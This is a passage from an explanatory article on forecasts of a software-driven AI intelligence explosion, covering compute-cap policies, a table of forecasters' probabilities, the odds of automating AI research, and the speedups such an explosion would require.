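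Forethought also expects plans that keep increasing compute while slowing the search for better algorithms to work less well than their supporters hope. If gains from better algorithms grow with scale, larger runs make good ideas easier to notice and open new pools of ideas to search. Forethought's example of such a plan is *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035.

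Neither policy would stop small-scale discovery. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible under a fairly low compute cap, and Josephson warned that advances that help at every scale make it harder to choose a threshold for regulation. A government that limits training runs would mostly limit developers' ability to validate discoveries and benefit from them.

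### How likely is an explosion?

Forecasters' probabilities differ partly because they refer to different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, April 2025 | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Ho, February 2026 | Software improves 100,000-fold in a year | About 15% |
| Greenblatt, in an online exchange with Davidson | A software-only explosion is feasible and brings gains of more than 500x beyond the existing trend | About 50%, later about 60% |

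Davidson and Ho use almost the same definition, and Ho's 15% falls within Davidson's range. Greenblatt's figure is much higher, but a 500-fold gain is only about five years of progress at the rate he assumed. He also did not require the gain to happen within a year, and feasibility is a weaker condition than an actual explosion.

Davidson said he considers every value of r between 0.4 and 3.6 equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which implies a 58% chance that r starts above 1. This is a still weaker condition, because progress would accelerate at first but could slow down again long before a 100,000-fold improvement.

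An explosion also requires automated researchers good enough to replace human ones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Programmers already seem to be getting more done with AI. Epoch AI reports that on OpenAI's Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors added code representing a very large amount of effort rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

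The speedup needed for a 100,000-fold improvement in a year depends on how fast software is improving now. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, progress would have to become five times faster on average. At 3x a year, it would have to become about ten times faster, and if efficiency doubles only every 13 months when compute is fixed, about 18 times faster. A ρ of −0.4, the value based on manufacturing, caps the speedup at 5.7x, which would barely allow the fivefold speedup and would rule out the other two. A ρ of −0.2 would allow all three, ignoring diminishing returns, but the 18-fold speedup would take about 37,000 times today's research labor.
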